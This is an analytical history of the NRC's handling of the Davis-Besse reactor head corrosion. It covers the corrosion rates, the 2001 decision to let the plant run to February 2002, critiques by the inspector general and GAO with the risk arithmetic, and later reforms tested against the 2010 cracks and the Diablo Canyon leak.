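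Davis-Besse had made the same mistake shortly before. In March 1992 its staff found a leaking flange on the pipe that connected the head's vent to a steam generator. They expected negligible corrosion and ran the reactor for another year. By the time they repaired the flange, the acid had removed an inch and an eighth of steel, according to an NRC resident inspector the task force interviewed. The plant therefore had evidence against the belief before the NRC endorsed it in November 1993.

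### The corrosion arithmetic

The dispute over whether the acid was wet or dry mattered because dry acid would take centuries to corrode through the head, while wet acid could do it in months. The table shows how long each corrosion rate would take to penetrate the full 6.63 inches of carbon steel.

| Condition | Corrosion rate | Time to penetrate 6.63 inches |
|---|---|---|
| Dry crystals at 500°F | 0.8 to 1.6 mils a month | About 345 to 690 years |
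| Davis-Besse, if corrosion began in 1996 | About 1.1 inches a year on average | About 6 years |
| Tests representing a nozzle leak | Around 4 inches a year | About 20 months |
| Wet acid at about 200°F | 400 mils a month | About 17 months |

At 4 inches a year, acid could have eaten through a sound head in the roughly 22 months between the April 2000 outage and the February 2002 shutdown, and workers might not have had even one outage in which to notice. The industry had expected corrosion to take at least six years to bring the head to its code limit, which would have given workers about three outages to find it.

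This is the best argument that a perfect inspection in 2000 could have failed, but 4 inches a year is at the upper end of the range, and the damage probably took longer. The NRC task force thought that the cavity began to form in the latter half of the 1990s and that the company could have identified the cracking and leakage as early as 1996. If corrosion began in spring 1996 and proceeded steadily, it had removed about 4.5 inches of steel by April 2000. If it began in early 1998, it had removed about 3.5 inches. Corrosion may well have sped up as the leak grew, which would mean the cavity was shallower in 2000. Even so, if the task force's dates are right, there was probably some damage under the acid for workers to find that year.

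### What France did after Bugey

French regulators set stricter rules for the same kind of nozzle. They worried about corrosion of the head as well as broken nozzles, and required operators in principle to avoid any crack through a nozzle wall during an operating cycle. Operators had to test nozzles with eddy currents even without signs of cracking. From the early 1990s, they also had to remove the insulation and look at the head during every outage.

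French plants with signs of cracking had to test more often, so it made economic sense to replace whole vessel heads, and operators began to do so. Cattenom 2 got a new head after about four years of operation. The French also rejected the models that the American industry used to rank its plants, partly because identical samples of Alloy 600 had cracked after very different lengths of time.

The French rule was meant to stop the coolant from getting out, so it did not depend on knowing how quickly acid would corrode a head. The American licence also forbade leakage through a nozzle, but the NRC relied on visual inspections, which could find a crack only after it had leaked.

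American staff knew about the French measures. The NRC task force's preliminary notes describe a "mind set" in the agency that the French had overreacted, and record that nobody at the NRC asked them why they were replacing vessel heads.

There was some reason to think American plants were different. In the foreign inspections covered by the NRC's 1994 technical report, 101 of 4,181 nozzles at 67 plants showed signs of cracking. Point Beach 1, an American plant, had none after 23 years, while Bugey had a leak after ten. The report attributed this to a different manufacturing process for Point Beach's nozzles. But Point Beach was the only American plant in that comparison, so its results could show that some American nozzles were sound, but little about those at Davis-Besse.

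### Why the NRC did not check the assumptions

Because cracking was not considered an immediate danger, testing for it seemed much less urgent. In 1993 the NRC's staff thought that plants should test their nozzles for cracks, but did not require it because of the radiation workers would receive. The NRC task force found no sign that the industry had given the agency detailed estimates of the dose. The task force's preliminary notes contain an estimate of 5.7 rem, a unit of radiation dose, for testing every nozzle at Davis-Besse, which is less than workers had received from cleaning the head.

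The NRC made one early check on the walkdowns. After Generic Letter 88-05, its staff and contractors audited the boric acid programmes at ten plants, including Davis-Besse, mostly by reading documents and talking to staff. They rated the Davis-Besse programme satisfactory but recommended formal training for the people who did the inspections and written records of their findings. The NRC did not follow up on either recommendation, and the company could later find no evidence that it had carried them out. According to the preliminary notes, the audit did not cover the reactor head.

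After that, each organisation relied on another to do the checking. The NRC accepted the owners group's assessment and typically did not verify that members did what the group had promised, while the group assumed they would. At Davis-Besse, several engineers and managers knew little about the assessment, and one engineer said he had never read it.

If the NRC had classified nozzle cracking or boric acid corrosion as a "generic issue", a formal category for safety problems shared by many plants, it would have had to verify the companies' work through inspections. But some staff considered the generic-issue process too slow and preferred to send letters and notices. The agency issued 17 of these on boric acid between 1980 and early 2002, though none between 1998 and 2000.

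Cuts then weakened the NRC's ability to learn from other plants. In 1999 it abolished the office it had created after Three Mile Island to study long-term patterns in operating experience. According to the preliminary notes, the office once had more than 80 full-time posts, and the remaining capacity was 2.5. That comparison may exaggerate the loss, because other offices took over some of the functions. The cuts cannot explain the 1993 agreement, which the agency made while the office still existed, but they made it less likely that anyone would return to the question.

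By then, official guidance treated the answer as settled. *XI.M10 (NUREG-1801 R0)*, a licence renewal page from the Electric Power Research Institute, the industry's research body, describes the 1988 measures as effective against boric acid corrosion. It cites the same notice in which the NRC reported the failure at Calvert Cliffs.

### How far the belief excuses the inspectors

The belief was widespread, but some people at the NRC knew it was wrong. The NRC task force found that the test results were known within the agency but not widely recognised. It also wrote in its preliminary notes that staff did not know about the head corrosion at Turkey Point and Salem. The belief was therefore shared partly because the agency had failed to combine what it knew. An inspector who consulted a specialist in 2000 might have got the right or wrong answer depending on which specialist they asked.

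The rust on the filters is harder to reconcile with the belief, because dry acid should have produced very little rust. Someone who held that belief had reason to look for the source of the rust elsewhere before suspecting the head, but not to give up the search without finding it.

The 1993 agreement itself gave a resident inspector grounds to object to the restart. Under the agreement, a leaking nozzle was tolerable only if workers could see the leak, and by April 2000 they could not see the nozzles at the centre of the head. But to make that objection, an inspector would have needed to know the assumptions in the NRC's evaluation.

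At least one company engineer linked the deposits' colour to corrosion despite the theory. On 6 April 2000 he started an inspection checklist for the head, recorded that the red-brown deposits showed corrosion, and recommended a detailed inspection. Nobody completed the checklist, and it contains no results from the inspection he recommended.

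## The 2001 decision to let the plant keep running

When NRC headquarters took up the Davis-Besse vessel head in August 2001, its staff were worried about a nozzle breaking off, not about corrosion. They asked for an inspection by the end of the year and drafted an order to enforce it, then agreed to let the reactor run until 16 February 2002. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the company's costs had largely driven this change, but the commissioners rejected that conclusion. GAO criticised the risk estimate that some of the staff had relied on.

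### Bulletin 2001-01

In the bulletin, dated 3 August, the NRC (2001) asked every operator of a pressurized water reactor for information about cracks and leaks in its nozzles. Companies have to answer a bulletin but do not have to follow its recommendations. The industry had ranked the country's 69 such reactors by how closely their operating time and temperature matched those of Oconee 3, where large cracks had appeared that spring. According to GAO, five reactors had known cracks, and seven more, including Davis-Besse, were highly susceptible. The NRC wanted all 12 inspected by 31 December. A company that wanted to wait could instead explain why its reactor would still meet the regulations until the inspection.

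The 31 December date had no scientific basis. It gave companies five months to use a planned outage or arrange an extra one. Steven Long, a senior NRC risk analyst, opposed the eventual decision. He explained in a memorandum to the commissioners, *Clarification of the Extent of My Dissent with the Agency's Decision* (2003), that few contractors could do the inspections and that some plants already planned to refuel before the end of the year. Brian Sheron, a manager in the NRC's Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation, complained in Ideastream's *Regulating the NRC* (2002) that David Lochbaum of the Union of Concerned Scientists had misunderstood the request to inspect by that date.

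By then, Lochbaum and Paul Gunter, of the Nuclear Information and Resource Service, had used internal e-mails and briefing papers to reconstruct the autumn's negotiations. Their report, *Anatomy of a Flawed Decision* (2002), is a fierce attack on the NRC, but the dated documents it quotes are useful even to readers who disagree with its commentary.

FirstEnergy replied on 4 September that it would inspect the nozzles after its planned shutdown at the end of March. Sheron phoned on 28 September to say that this was not good enough. In early October the company asked where the December date had come from, and why the NRC had included all reactors that would reach Oconee 3's condition within five years of full-power operation, when an industry group had set the limit at three. Davis-Besse had been 3.1 years away in March. Gunter and Lochbaum pointed out that it had kept running since then, so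 by October it was within the industry group's three-year limit as well.

Davis-Besse was one of seven operating reactors built by Babcock & Wilcox. The NRC staff were concerned because inspectors had found leaking nozzles at the other six by the end of October, and only Davis-Besse's operator had not yet properly inspected the nozzles. Three of the six leaking reactors also had cracks running around a nozzle.

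### The draft order

In mid-October, NRC staff listed four reactors whose owners had sent unacceptable answers. Dominion Energy agreed to shut down its two, North Anna 2 and Surry 2, before the deadline. That left Davis-Besse and Michigan's D.C. Cook 2. The NRC eventually accepted a mid-January shutdown for D.C. Cook 2, giving its owner credit for about a month that the reactor had been out of operation that autumn.

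On 31 October, Sheron and another manager, Jack Strosnider, decided that any shutdown order should take effect on 31 December rather than immediately. Gunter and Lochbaum called this the fundamental mistake. Sheron wrote in an e-mail on 15 November that the agency could have argued for an immediate shutdown but was using its discretion to let the plants run until 31 December, "but not beyond". A colleague, John Zwolinski, wrote the next day that it would be "punitive" to stop a plant at once and leave it idle for a month while its owner waited for inspection equipment.

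At a public meeting on 8 November, NRC staff told the company that they had too little information to conclude there was reasonable assurance of adequate protection, the agency's basic safety standard. After the meeting, the company's vice-president, Guy Campbell, agreed with Long that nozzles at Davis-Besse were leaking. Such leaks would have breached the licence, but nobody had yet seen one.

Samuel Collins, then director of the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation, sent the draft order to the agency's executive director on 21 November, and it then went to the commissioners for information. GAO found that in 28 years the NRC had issued only one enforcement order to shut down an operating power plant. That order was for Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania in 1987, after control room staff had slept on duty.

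### The February compromise

In late November, the NRC told FirstEnergy that the order had gone to the commissioners and asked whether the company could do anything to make the order unnecessary. FirstEnergy offered to bring its refueling outage forward by six weeks, to 16 February, and to take three precautions until then.

| Precaution | Reduction the company claimed in the risk from a cracked nozzle | Response |
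|---|---|---|
| Lower the coolant's temperature from 605°F to 598°F | 16 percent | An NRC official called the measures "window dressing" |
| Assign an operator to switch over the emergency pumps | 17 percent | NRC staff thought this would reduce the risk significantly |
| Postpone maintenance on emergency cooling systems | 17 percent | Gunter and Lochbaum noted that the NRC had often approved such maintenance as safe |

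Cracks grow more slowly in cooler metal, but the company was offering to run the reactor only seven degrees cooler for about two months. Allen Hiser, an NRC engineer, calculated that this would reduce a crack's growth by less than two degrees of the nozzle's 360-degree circumference. Some of the cracks at Oconee had extended about 165 degrees around the nozzle.

The operator seemed more valuable. If a nozzle broke off, emergency pumps would refill the reactor from a large outdoor tank. Before the tank ran dry, someone would have to switch the pumps to the water collecting at the bottom of the containment building. According to an NRC e-mail, failure to make this switch accounted for 80 percent of the estimated risk of core damage. The NRC's staff believed that FirstEnergy would reserve an operator for this job.

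On 7 December, three days after the NRC had accepted the offer, Christine Lipa of the NRC reported that she and Doug Simpkins had checked the arrangement at the plant. Each day the company would brief an existing operator, who did not hold an NRC licence and would still do his usual rounds. It was not adding any staff. Gareth Parry, an NRC risk analyst, thought this added at most "another pair of eyes" and could not imagine that it made the plant significantly safer. The NRC could probably have learned these details from a short conversation with the company before the decision.

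In an e-mail of 27 November, Richard Barrett, an NRC manager, had worked out how the offer would affect crack growth. If the December deadline allowed one unit of growth, waiting until the end of March would allow four, and stopping in mid-February at the lower temperature would allow 2.1. He called this "a pretty good compromise". The method was reasonable for comparing dates, but it could not show how much growth was safe, because nobody knew how large the cracks already were.

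Long described the meeting at which managers and technical staff considered the offer. In a show of hands on whether to issue the order, three reviewers were in favour and the managers, who substantially outnumbered the reviewers, were against. Everyone then agreed that the plant was unlikely to eject a nozzle before 16 February. Collins concluded on 29 November that the reactor could safely run until that date, and the NRC formally accepted the offer on 4 December.

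### The inspector general's findings and the Commission's reply

The inspector general's December 2002 inquiry ended with five findings. Richard Meserve, the NRC's chairman, replied for all five commissioners on 8 January. Meserve (2003), in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*, accepted one finding in part and called the others "unjustified, unfair, and misleading".

| | The inspector general's finding | The Commission's answer |
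|---|---|---|
| 1 | Staff considered the cost of an early shutdown, and a wish to reduce it drove the delay "in large part". This suited the NRC's goal of cutting unnecessary burdens on companies but went against the purpose of the bulletin. | Incorrect. The NRC considers costs only after it is satisfied about safety, and its experts had agreed that there was no significant safety concern. |
| 2 | The December date had no scientific basis. Staff could not defend it against a slightly later one, although Collins had said that nobody could assure adequate protection without the inspection. | Misleading. The company was going to inspect in any case, and staff had to decide only whether a later date was acceptable. |
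| 3 | The NRC seemed to require absolute proof of a safety problem before it would shut a plant, when a lack of reasonable assurance should have been enough. | Incorrect. Staff needed proof of a leak only to cite a breach of the licence, and they had based the draft order on other grounds. |
| 4 | Collins told investigators that he had never intended to issue the order because he lacked a regulatory basis, yet all the responsible staff had approved it and raised no such concern. | No senior member of staff remembered Collins raising these doubts. The NRC would have issued the order if the company had not justified a later date. |
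| 5 | Staff documented the case for a shutdown well. They then accepted the February date without fully understanding the company's precautions or recording their own analysis. | Correct in part. Staff should have written down their reasons sooner and made sure they understood the precautions, but the mistake about the operator did not affect their risk assessment. |

Meserve objected to how the inspector general had used the draft order. He wrote that staff had prepared it in case they needed it and had told the commissioners that they were still open to new information. The bulletin supports him on this point, since the NRC had invited companies to justify a later inspection. He also complained that readers might conclude, as he believed the New York Times had, that the staff had knowingly tolerated the corrosion. The inspector general's findings concerned cracks in the nozzles, and nobody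 at headquarters knew about the cavity.

He was less convincing when he cited the experts' agreement in answer to the first and second findings. Six weeks later, Long wrote to the commissioners to correct this account. Long had agreed that a nozzle was unlikely to break off by 16 February, but not that this meant there was "no significant safety concern". A plant can fall well short of what its licence requires even if an accident is unlikely in the next few weeks. GAO also found that some staff had worried about letting the plant keep running, although none had told managers that the cracks were probably bad enough to make it unsafe.

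NRC officials gave different accounts of whether a lack of proof kept them from ordering a shutdown. Some told GAO that they needed direct proof of a leak first, which GAO described as a Catch-22 because the only way to get the proof was to shut the reactor down and look. But when the NRC (2004) replied to a draft of GAO's report, it said that its lawyers had not objected to the order and that it had not dropped the order for lack of a legal basis. Collins had told the inspector general almost the opposite.

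Long argued that the NRC could order an inspection to get information, without having to accuse the company of breaking its licence. He said it could justify the order using its judgement about what had happened at six similar reactors. He found it ironic that managers would not let the staff use evidence from other plants to infer a leak at Davis-Besse, but accepted a risk estimate based on evidence from other plants and laboratories.

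If the NRC had the legal power to issue the order, as the commissioners insisted, its managers chose not to use it. Even if the inspector general's third finding is wrong about the law, it may still describe how some managers thought.

### How the risk estimate worked

Core damage frequency is the estimated number of accidents per year that would damage a reactor's fuel. Analysts calculate it by multiplying the frequency of an initial failure by the chance that the safety systems will then fail to protect the fuel. The baseline estimate for Davis-Besse, from all the causes its analysts had considered, was between 40 and 66 in a million per year.

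For a cracked nozzle, the NRC's staff used two numbers, which GAO later published:

- the chance that a nozzle would break off and cause a loss-of-coolant accident: 2 in 100 per year
- the chance that such an accident would damage the core, as estimated by the company: 2.7 in 1,000

Multiplying these numbers gives an increase in core damage frequency of 54 in a million per year, or about 1 in 18,500. This nearly doubles or more than doubles the plant's baseline risk, depending on which baseline estimate is right.

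Multiplying the added frequency of 54 in a million per year by the 47-day delay from 31 December to 16 February gives an added probability of about 7 in a million. The NRC gave the figure as 5 in a million, or 1 in 200,000, which is slightly lower than the result from its own inputs. The difference did not affect how it classified the risk.

The NRC had no specific guidance for deciding whether to shut down a plant in this situation, so its staff used Regulatory Guide 1.174, which they normally applied when a company asked to change its licence. Under that guide, they would generally accept a change that raised the core damage frequency by less than 1 in a million per year, and generally refuse one that raised it by more than 10 in a million per year. They would consider a change between those limits after further analysis.

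The table applies the same arithmetic to the other periods at issue.

| Period | Days | Added probability of core damage |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December to 16 February, the delay the NRC accepted | 47 | 7 in a million |
| 31 December to 31 March, the delay the company first wanted | 90 | 13 in a million |
| 3 August to 31 December, from the bulletin to the deadline | 150 | 22 in a million |
| A full year | 365 | 54 in a million |

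The NRC compared the probability over each period with the annual limits. By that method, the February date falls in the middle band and the company's original date falls in the band for refusal. The compromise changed the band mostly because it shortened the delay.

The 150-day figure explains why Long called the argument illogical. The cracked nozzles already posed a risk before 1 January. If the staff had applied the same test when they issued the bulletin, they could not have justified waiting until 31 December, so it made little sense to use the test to justify waiting even longer. His objection was reasonable, because the NRC's managers counted the risk only from the deadline and left out about three quarters of what had built up since they asked for the inspections.

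He also explained that staff could not issue an order just because a risk exceeded the guide's limits. They had to show that the plant was breaking a rule or that the public lacked adequate protection, and the NRC had never set a numerical threshold for adequate protection. Long inferred from what the agency tolerated elsewhere that the threshold must be above 100 in a million per year. Two of the 69 reactors could then eject a nozzle every year without the average increase in risk exceeding that threshold. Yet the NRC's regulations required the coolant boundary to have an "extremely low probability" of leaking or rupturing. In his view, managers had replaced that rule with a much weaker one without consulting anybody.

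### GAO's objections and the NRC's answer

GAO asked three engineering professors to review the estimate. They concluded that it was too low, that the NRC had not properly analysed its uncertainty, and that even the uncorrected estimate exceeded the agency's own limits.

GAO and the NRC disagreed about which number to compare with the limits. GAO used the full-year rate of 54 in a million, more than five times the upper limit. The NRC replied that this rate was an intermediate step, because nobody had proposed running the plant for a year without an inspection. Averaged over the whole year, the extra risk from seven weeks of operation came to about 5 in a million. The NRC argued that without this averaging, seven weeks would look as dangerous as 52. GAO answered that the NRC was confusing a probability with a frequency, and that the NRC's records contained no evidence for its version.

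A shorter exposure carries less risk, as the NRC said, but averaging a brief danger over a year can make even a severe one look small. The agency had another guide that dealt with this problem. It suggested a limit of 0.5 in a million on the added probability when a company wanted to relax its licence requirements, and the Davis-Besse figure was ten times as high. The NRC said that this limit applied only to safety equipment out of service for short periods, and was meant to prevent very high risks lasting a few hours. Neither guide quite fitted a reactor with suspected cracks, and the answer could depend on which one a decision-maker chose.

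In 2004, the agency claimed that the risk estimate had been within the guidelines. But in a status report of 30 November 2001, quoted by Gunter and Lochbaum, the staff acknowledged that the risk could be "above the normally accepted guidelines", while arguing that it would not be an undue risk to the public. That position is defensible, but it counts against the agency's later claim.

The estimate was also much more uncertain than a single figure suggests. In a briefing that day, the staff put the added core damage frequency between 1.1 and 130 in a million per year, before allowing for the company's precautions. Over 47 days, the top of that range gives about 17 in a million, which is in the band for refusal even by the NRC's method. GAO's consultants thought a proper analysis would have shown that the estimate was of questionable value.

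They also criticised what the staff had left out, above all corrosion, which they thought the NRC could have anticipated from published tests and French experience. The NRC answered that any risk assessment assumes the company has provided complete and accurate information, which FirstEnergy had not, and that leaks at the six similar reactors had caused no corrosion. Leaving corrosion out was an understandable mistake, given what most of the staff believed about boric acid.

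There was less excuse for leaving out the four nozzles at the centre of the head. The company's assessment covered only the other 65 because it discounted the possibility of a central nozzle breaking off. But in a status report of 20 November, the staff noted that inspectors at Oconee 3 had within the past week found a crack running around a nozzle in one of those four positions. According to Long, the 65 nozzles did not include the Davis-Besse nozzle later found to have such a crack, or the two with cavities beside them.

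### Five safety principles

The borrowed guide contained five principles, only one of which concerned risk. In mid-September the staff had concluded that Davis-Besse met only one of the five, compliance with the inspection requirements. They restated their position on 30 November, in slides for the commissioners' assistants, after managers had decided to accept the February date. The agency did not send the company a written justification until 3 December 2002, a year after the decision and nine months after workers found the cavity.

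| Principle | Staff slides, November 2001 | Written justification, December 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| The plant meets current regulations | Probably not, if someone inspected it that day | Yes, because the company's inspections followed the engineering code |
| Several barriers protect the public | One of the three was probably degraded | Yes, all three were intact and reliable |
| Safety margins are sufficient | Probably reduced | Yes, because even the largest cracks found at other plants had left a considerable margin |
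| Any added risk is small | Between 1.1 and 130 in a million per year | Yes, the estimate was consistent with the guide |
| Someone monitors the effect | Not until the inspection | Not relevant to a period of about six weeks |

Gunter and Lochbaum went a little too far in taking the slides as proof that the NRC had knowingly broken its own policy. The guide was written for licence changes, and GAO pointed out that the guide did not explain what to do when a plant failed to meet a principle. But the slides show that staff still had serious doubts about the plant after the decision, and the written justification does not explain how anyone resolved them.

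### How near the plant came to an accident

The NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005) used what workers had later found to estimate the added probability of core damage at 6 in 1,000, or about 1 in 170. The agency's precursor programme tracks events that could have led to a serious accident. According to Reyes's *Status of the Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, it counts any event that adds at least 1 in a million to the probability of core damage. An NRC memorandum classes events above 1 in 1,000 as "significant", and the estimate for Davis-Besse was six times that level.

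The figure is roughly 1,000 times the NRC's estimate for the 47-day delay, but the two measure different things. The later analysis covered the degraded conditions that existed before February 2002, not just the extra weeks. It also included two problems elsewhere in the plant: debris might have clogged the sump that collects water at the bottom of the containment building, and the high-pressure injection pumps might have been degraded.

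Both problems affected the systems needed to protect the fuel if the cladding had burst. In 2001 the NRC had relied on the company's estimate that these systems would fail to prevent core damage 2.7 times in 1,000. If the sump or the pumps would not have worked properly, that estimate was too low, and the calculation based on it understated the risk.

At a probability of 6 in 1,000, the plant would still most likely have avoided core damage. Even if the core had been damaged, the containment building might have kept most of the radioactive material from escaping. In November 2001 the staff estimated the chance of a large early release at 1.5 in 1,000.

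GAO reported evidence of cracking in the bulged cladding. Each extra week of corrosion could have widened the hole and put more strain on the cladding. In 47 days, corrosion would remove about half an inch of steel at the 4 inches a year seen in laboratory tests of nozzle leaks, or about an eighth of an inch at the slower average rate implied by corrosion that began in 1996.

The NRC argued that workers would have found the same corrosion if the reactor had stopped on 31 December. That is probably true, because most of the cavity must already have existed by then. If so, the delay caused little of the damage, but the NRC let the reactor run for 47 days with a cavity in its head that a timely inspection would have revealed.

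### Judging the decision by what the staff knew

Meserve called it "Monday-morning quarterbacking" to criticise the staff over corrosion they did not know about. He was right that the cavity alone cannot prove the decision wrong. But he also argued that the inspection had validated the staff's judgement, because the cracks were within the range they had predicted and none posed an immediate danger. By the same reasoning, those findings cannot vindicate the staff, because a decision to take a 1 in 50 chance will usually turn out well.

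The staff's prediction about the nozzles was reasonable given what they knew at the time. They had data on crack sizes from other reactors, and even those who wanted the order thought a nozzle was unlikely to break off in the time available. They had also persuaded the company to give up six weeks of operation. GAO criticized how the agency reached the decision, but wrote that it did "not necessarily question" the decision itself, given how little the NRC knew and that no accident occurred.

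The case for insisting on a December inspection was still stronger. The staff believed that the plant was probably leaking in breach of its licence, and an inspection would have shown whether it was. Their models of this kind of cracking were new and unreliable. As Long observed, managers were using an unreliable model to make the need for better data seem less urgent. This argument applied to cracks alone, without any knowledge of the corrosion, and the staff already had most of the grounds for it in November 2001.

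The company made false statements about its past inspections, and the NRC staff would have found it harder to accept a delay if they had known the truth. But the staff had already discounted those inspections when they drafted the shutdown order, and the company's last offer consisted mainly of an earlier shutdown date and three modest precautions. The deception therefore does not fully explain why the managers changed their minds.

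### What the evidence shows about cost and deference

Zwolinski's remark about punitive shutdowns is the clearest sign of concern for the companies, and it helps explain why the NRC chose 31 December over an immediate order. He was not simply trying to protect their profits, because a plant without inspection equipment could not have been inspected while it sat idle, though it would have been safer than if it were running. His argument does not support the later move to February, since the NRC had already allowed time to find equipment when it chose the December date.

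The evidence for that later move is weaker. The inspector general established that staff had considered the company's costs and the agency had a formal goal of reducing unnecessary burdens. GAO then searched the NRC's records and found nothing to support or refute the claim that costs drove the decision. The Commission answered that costs count only after safety, which would settle the matter if the staff had first reached a firm conclusion about safety. But the risk estimate ranged over a factor of 100, so a preference for sparing the company could easily have influenced which part of the range people took seriously, without anyone feeling they had traded safety for money.

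There is better evidence of deference. The NRC treated its deadline as negotiable, asked FirstEnergy what it could offer to avoid an order, and accepted a precaution before finding out what it involved. The NRC also allowed D.C. Cook a later date, so there is little reason to suspect that it was doing FirstEnergy a special favour. Dominion shut down two reactors early, which suggests that the threat of an order could work. FirstEnergy held out longer and got about half of the extra time it had asked for.

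The managers may have been persuaded by the crack calculations, the risk estimate, the shorter delay or some mixture of these. The evidence here does not show that they thought the plant was dangerous and let it run to save the company money. Officials who took part gave GAO conflicting accounts. Some said they had relied largely on the risk estimate, while another said he had ignored it. The NRC's own guidance required a record of how it reached such decisions, but nobody documented the meeting at which it agreed to let Davis-Besse run past the end of the year.

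## What changed afterwards, and whether it would catch a similar case

The NRC has made another corroded vessel head unlikely. There is much less evidence that its inspectors would now pursue the early signs of a different problem. In 2026 the agency decided to cut its routine inspection hours at operating plants by more than a third.

### The 51 recommendations

The NRC's *Consolidated Recommendations* lists all 51 recommendations the task force made. In November 2002 a team of senior managers accepted all but two. Carl Paperiello, a deputy executive director, explained their reasons in a memorandum (Paperiello 2002, in *Senior Management Review of the Lessons-Learned Report*). The officials who concurred in the memorandum included Samuel Collins, who a year earlier had accepted the February shutdown date.

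The managers rejected a recommendation that the NRC study how companies took cost into account when inspecting and repairing nozzles. The study might have compared the cost, time and radiation dose of tests that go beyond visual inspection. The managers replied that the NRC's role was to set requirements, and that companies could choose how to meet them for economic or other reasons. Their decision is hard to defend, because the study could have provided the dose estimates that the NRC apparently lacked when it declined to require such tests in 1993.

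The managers also refused to let staff formally review important industry reports that nobody had submitted to the NRC. They said existing rules already determined what companies had to submit, and that the NRC's researchers could still read other reports to keep up to date.

The managers gave 21 of the 49 accepted recommendations high priority, 16 medium and 12 low. The table sorts the recommendations most closely related to on-site inspectors' work by the problem each would fix.

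| Recommended change | Priority | What it would fix |
|---|---|---|
| Bare-metal and non-visual inspections of vessel heads and nozzles | High | This defect |
| NRC inspection of companies' boric acid programmes | High | This defect |
| Inspector training in boric acid corrosion and nozzle cracking | High | This defect |
| Action levels for rising unidentified leakage | High | Coolant leaks of any origin |
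| Training in a questioning attitude | High | Failure to pursue weak signs |
| Assessment of long-standing problems and deferred modifications | High | Failure to pursue weak signs |
| Follow-up of issues too minor to count as findings | Low | Failure to pursue weak signs |
| Better summaries for choosing which condition reports to study | Low | Failure to connect weak signs |
| Minimum staffing levels for resident inspectors | Low | Gaps in coverage on site |

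The managers paid attention to the general problem but gave low priority to several changes in daily inspection work. One reason was that the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation believed it had already dealt with the follow-up of minor issues. In January 2002, two months before workers found the cavity, it had revised the procedure for inspecting how companies find and correct problems. The managers did not check whether this or other completed work satisfied the task force.

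Paperiello's memorandum also identified the "fundamental difficulty" as the company's and the NRC's failure to recognise what the various signs might mean. The managers expected refresher training on the Reactor Oversight Process to address this, but gave it low priority.

### New rules for vessel heads and inspectors

The old rules had let companies leave the insulation on the vessel head. In 2003 the NRC ordered companies with susceptible plants to examine the head's surface for leaks and boric acid, and to test the nozzles by methods that could find cracks before they leaked. The agency worked with the American Society of Mechanical Engineers to put long-term inspection requirements into the engineering code. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Improvements Resulting From Davis-Besse Incident*, many plants later installed new heads made with more crack-resistant alloys.

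Under these rules, companies had to look for cracks whether or not anyone thought boric acid was dangerous, so the agency depended much less on an inspector's suspicions.

Other changes affected the inspectors' own work. The NRC digest of 2014 describes a web-based training system, more attention to long-standing problems, and an audit every three years of a sample of each company's promises to the agency. An internal clearinghouse began to collect reports of problems at American and foreign plants, and its staff met daily to screen new ones. The agency also set new expectations for how long headquarters project managers should stay assigned to a plant, how often they should visit it, and how they should communicate with the resident inspectors.

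In response to the low-priority recommendation on staffing, the NRC began to track gaps in permanent coverage of the resident and senior resident inspector posts at each site, and set a minimum of 90 percent. Davis-Besse would have failed this test in 1999 but would have passed it in April 2000, when both posts were filled.

### What GAO thought was missing

GAO concluded in May 2004 that severe head corrosion was unlikely to happen again soon, but that an unrelated incident could. More than half of the NRC's planned actions were still incomplete. GAO was more concerned about three weaknesses that the NRC had no plans to address: it could not reliably detect early signs of declining safety, it lacked specific guidance for shutdown decisions, and it did not systematically check whether its responses to incidents had worked.

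Reviews of incidents at other plants had already identified problems, including poor communication, that later contributed to the failure at Davis-Besse. The task force consulted the agency's reports on South Texas, Millstone and Indian Point 2, and recommended checking whether past lessons had led to effective action. The senior managers accepted the recommendation and gave it medium priority.

The NRC rejected GAO's recommendation for a method of detecting early decline. It argued that collecting the information would involve it directly in how a company ran its plant, which was management's job. The concern was reasonable because the oversight system depended on companies remaining responsible for safety. But GAO said it wanted the NRC to analyse changes in a company's performance or approach to safety, not to tell the company how to run the plant. At Davis-Besse, the company repeatedly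 postponed installing access doors, a sign that an inspector could have followed without taking part in management.

The agency later moved some way towards GAO's position. It concluded that weaknesses in safety culture (how far an organisation puts safety ahead of its other priorities) were among the root causes of the corrosion, and it added ways of detecting such weaknesses to the Reactor Oversight Process. At Davis-Besse it continued extra inspections until 2009 and reviewed 20 assessments by outside organisations. The NRC backgrounder describes these changes as improvements but gives no figures showing that the agency now recognises a declining plant sooner.

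### The cracks of 2010

In 2010, plant staff at Davis-Besse found cracked nozzles during one of the new head inspections that the NRC required. The company had replaced the corroded head before the restart in 2004, so the new cracks appeared after only about six years of operation. The NRC digest concludes that without the inspection the cracking would have progressed and could have led to a situation like the one in 2002.

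Staff found the same kind of defect at the same plant before it caused comparable damage, which is good evidence that the rules for vessel heads worked. We can learn little from this about the resident inspectors, because nobody had to interpret ambiguous signs.

### Corrosion under insulation at Diablo Canyon

A better test of the general reforms came ten years later at Diablo Canyon in California. On 23 July 2020, staff there found a leak in a pipe in Unit 2's auxiliary feedwater system, which supplies water to the steam generators when the reactor is shut down. Water trapped under metal-covered insulation had corroded through the pipe.

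The leak was small, 3.9 gallons per minute out of 410, and the company isolated it while keeping water flowing to the other steam generators. The NRC gave the company a finding of very low safety significance for failing to act on relevant experience at other plants. The danger was far smaller than at Davis-Besse, but steel had again corroded out of sight while inspectors visited the area.

The inspector general investigated after allegations that the NRC had inspected the system inadequately two months before the leak. NRC staff answered him point by point in the *Assessment of the Office of Inspector General Event Inquiry*.

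| The inspector general's finding | The staff's reply |
|---|---|
| Inspectors failed to identify "rain-soaked, long-degraded insulation" | Damage to the metal covering is common and does not by itself show that the pipe is corroded; inspectors may not remove insulation |
| Inspectors reported a complete walkdown in April 2020 but did not enter the area where the leak later occurred | They did not enter it for that inspection, but had toured it in January, February and March, and did so again in June and July |
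| They spent about five hours on direct inspection, divided between two reactors | They spent 9.5 hours, including work on documents and discussions, against an estimate of 12 |

The pandemic makes it harder to judge the inspectors. From March 2020 the NRC told resident inspectors to visit their sites once every three workdays and encouraged them to work remotely when possible. The staff also pointed out that the pipe was not under operating pressure until the system started up in July, and that it leaked only after nearly six days in use.

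The staff's argument about evidence rests on NRC guidance, under which a system is presumed to work once the company has declared it operable, until there is substantial evidence that it does not. A resident who noticed the damaged covering would have needed further evidence of corrosion before the company had to evaluate the pipe in detail. Only the company could remove the insulation to get that evidence.

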